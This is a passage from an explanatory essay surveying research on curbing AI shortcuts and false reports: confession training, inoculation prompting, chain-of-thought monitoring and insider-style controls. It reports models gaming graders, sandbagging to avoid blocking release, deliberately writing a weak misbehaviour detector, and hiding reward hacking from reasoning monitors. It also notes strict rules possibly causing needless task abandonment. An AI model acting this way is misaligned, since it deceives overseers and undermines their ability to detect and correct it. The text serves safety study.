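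On competition mathematics, which was easier for the models, a warning instead raised the share of answers that were both correct and sound from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly. This counts against the idea that they take shortcuts only when they have no alternative.

The fall in shortcuts may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the AI judges miss many shortcuts and a warned model might disguise them better. Still, an open refusal is often more useful than a guess presented as a derivation, because the user then knows the problem remains unsolved.

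A warning can work only if the model recognises what it is doing as a shortcut. Making the honest route easier doesn't depend on this. In OverclaimBench, for example, agents opened more of the files when told to use subagents.

### Rewarding a separate confession

If training teaches models to make false reports, developers can try to change what it rewards. But a single score often covers both the work and the report, so a model that admits a failure loses points, as in the worked example of a grader. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score the two separately.

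After the model answers, it is prompted for a confession. It lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. In training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the score for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for admitting it.

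The confession grader can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honest confessions should usually earn more reward than false ones. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose also that a false confession would fool the confession grader half the time. A true confession is easy to write, because the model can point to the trick, and easy to check, because the grader has to verify only one thing. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average.

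OpenAI tested this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, but the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader became worse at detecting these failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

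On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all its answers. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Even before training, the model's confessions were mostly accurate when it hadn't misbehaved. Training generally made the model more likely to admit failing to meet a particular requirement when it had misbehaved.

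The results seemed worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. Before the test, the model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay below the limit.

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was usually because they were confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because they hadn't noticed their mistake. This suggests that confessions would help less with motivated reasoning than with deliberate cheating, since a model that has persuaded itself that a real company is a simulation may not recognize that it has anything to confess.

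Barak and colleagues also tried giving confessions to monitors that look for misbehaviour. The monitors often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some tests confessions helped. In a confession, the model answers a fixed set of questions, so it may not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. But confessions can still work when a model writes no reasoning. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and notes that it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

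### Permitting the shortcut during training

Developers may not find every flaw in their graders, so some training will probably keep rewarding shortcuts. *Inoculation prompting* aims to keep models that learn these shortcuts from becoming broadly harmful. Developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, models did not become broadly harmful if the prompts had asked for insecure code. The method draws on both the training and the copying explanations.

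The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the main experiment, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

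The researchers then repeated the training with different instructions. In one version, they told the model that "your task is just to make the grading script pass". According to Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026), this kind of permission reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. Strict warnings against cheating increased the wider misbehaviour.

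Ren and colleagues found that warnings reduced shortcuts in models that had finished training, which is consistent with this. If training forbids cheating but still rewards it, the model earns points for disobeying, whereas a model warned after training gets no reward for ignoring the warning.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to cheat without permission became broadly misaligned, while those that had permission scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

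Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could give this permission in advance, which would help if they didn't control the later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after RL taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without this training. On a combined scale where higher scores are worse, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

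Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. But documents worked when they created a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views. A developer who only asked the model for its opinions would have missed the difference, because in both cases the model seemed to have accepted what it had read.

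*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for cases where better grading would be too expensive or impossible. The aim was to improve how models behave later, without the instruction. Another difficulty is choosing the instruction, because it can be hard to predict which ones will work, according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The post also reports that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the effect.

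Anthropic already uses inoculation when training Claude, as a precaution against cheating it fails to detect. In the November 2025 experiment, however, giving the model permission to cheat barely changed how much it cheated. Developers still need to improve the grading so that an agent reads all of a user's files when asked.

### Leaving the written reasoning unpunished

Penalising a model when a monitor finds it planning a shortcut in its chain of thought may teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. This could happen if training shapes behaviour through what the grader can see, because the model avoids the penalty whether it gives up the shortcut or just stops mentioning it.

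Google found evidence of this in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

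When the grader could see the model's reasoning, mentions of reward hacking fell, so anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a monitor that read o3-mini's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. Adding the monitor to the training reward helped at first, but with heavier training the models learned to hide their intentions, so a developer who stopped early might see only the benefit.

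Not penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning preserves evidence but doesn't guarantee that the evidence is complete or true. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it was when Google released the model, because the relevant test didn't yet exist.

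A monitor can also accept an excuse that the model seems to accept, as happened in Howe and Carroll's experiments. Developers can guard against this by comparing the model's reasoning with its actions and by penalising bad actions wherever they can detect them. Penalising actions may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

### Treating the system as a fallible employee

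Companies divide responsibilities, limit access and keep records, even though employees are usually honest and careful. These precautions don't depend on knowing whether a mistake came from carelessness, ambition or a misunderstanding, so they suit AI systems whose failings have disputed causes.

One such precaution is to have someone else check the work. In their study of shortcuts, Ren and colleagues did not let any model judge its own solutions. A single AI judge agreed with human experts on 71.6% of solutions, while a panel of up to three agreed on 75.4%. Letting models also judge their own work would have raised the panel's agreement to 77.7%, but Ren and colleagues excluded self-judging to make comparisons between models fairer. The panel's small gain over a single judge suggests that adding reviewers is no substitute for better evidence.

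Review also takes time, so it should concentrate on the claims that matter most. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a repair as "already on that PR", meaning it was in a proposed set of changes. But the project had accepted those changes more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so they did not include it. A developer who believed the report might have released software without the repair, whereas a wrong count of files would often do little harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that reports should name the version tested, the test conditions and anything still unchecked, so reviewers know where to look.

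In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing tasks. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

If models followed this rule, an agent that could pass a test only by breaking into another company would stop and report failure. But writing the rule down doesn't make failure score better than cheating. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that a strict version might also lead models to give up on some tasks they could do. A model could also break the rule without realising it, as Claude Opus 4.7 might have done when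 it assumed a real company was part of its exercise.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). An authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

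Lenat had used a simple version of this approach when he put some of Eurisko's code where the program couldn't change it. Such restrictions don't depend on the system's good intentions, but people have to set them up correctly. Anthropic's security exercises went wrong partly because a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

The comparison with employees is weakest where it assumes that different workers make different mistakes. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same habits, and agents can learn to cheat from one another. A second copy is therefore a less independent reviewer than a second employee. Being able to stop an agent helps only if someone notices the problem in time, which is hard when people mainly read the agent's own report.
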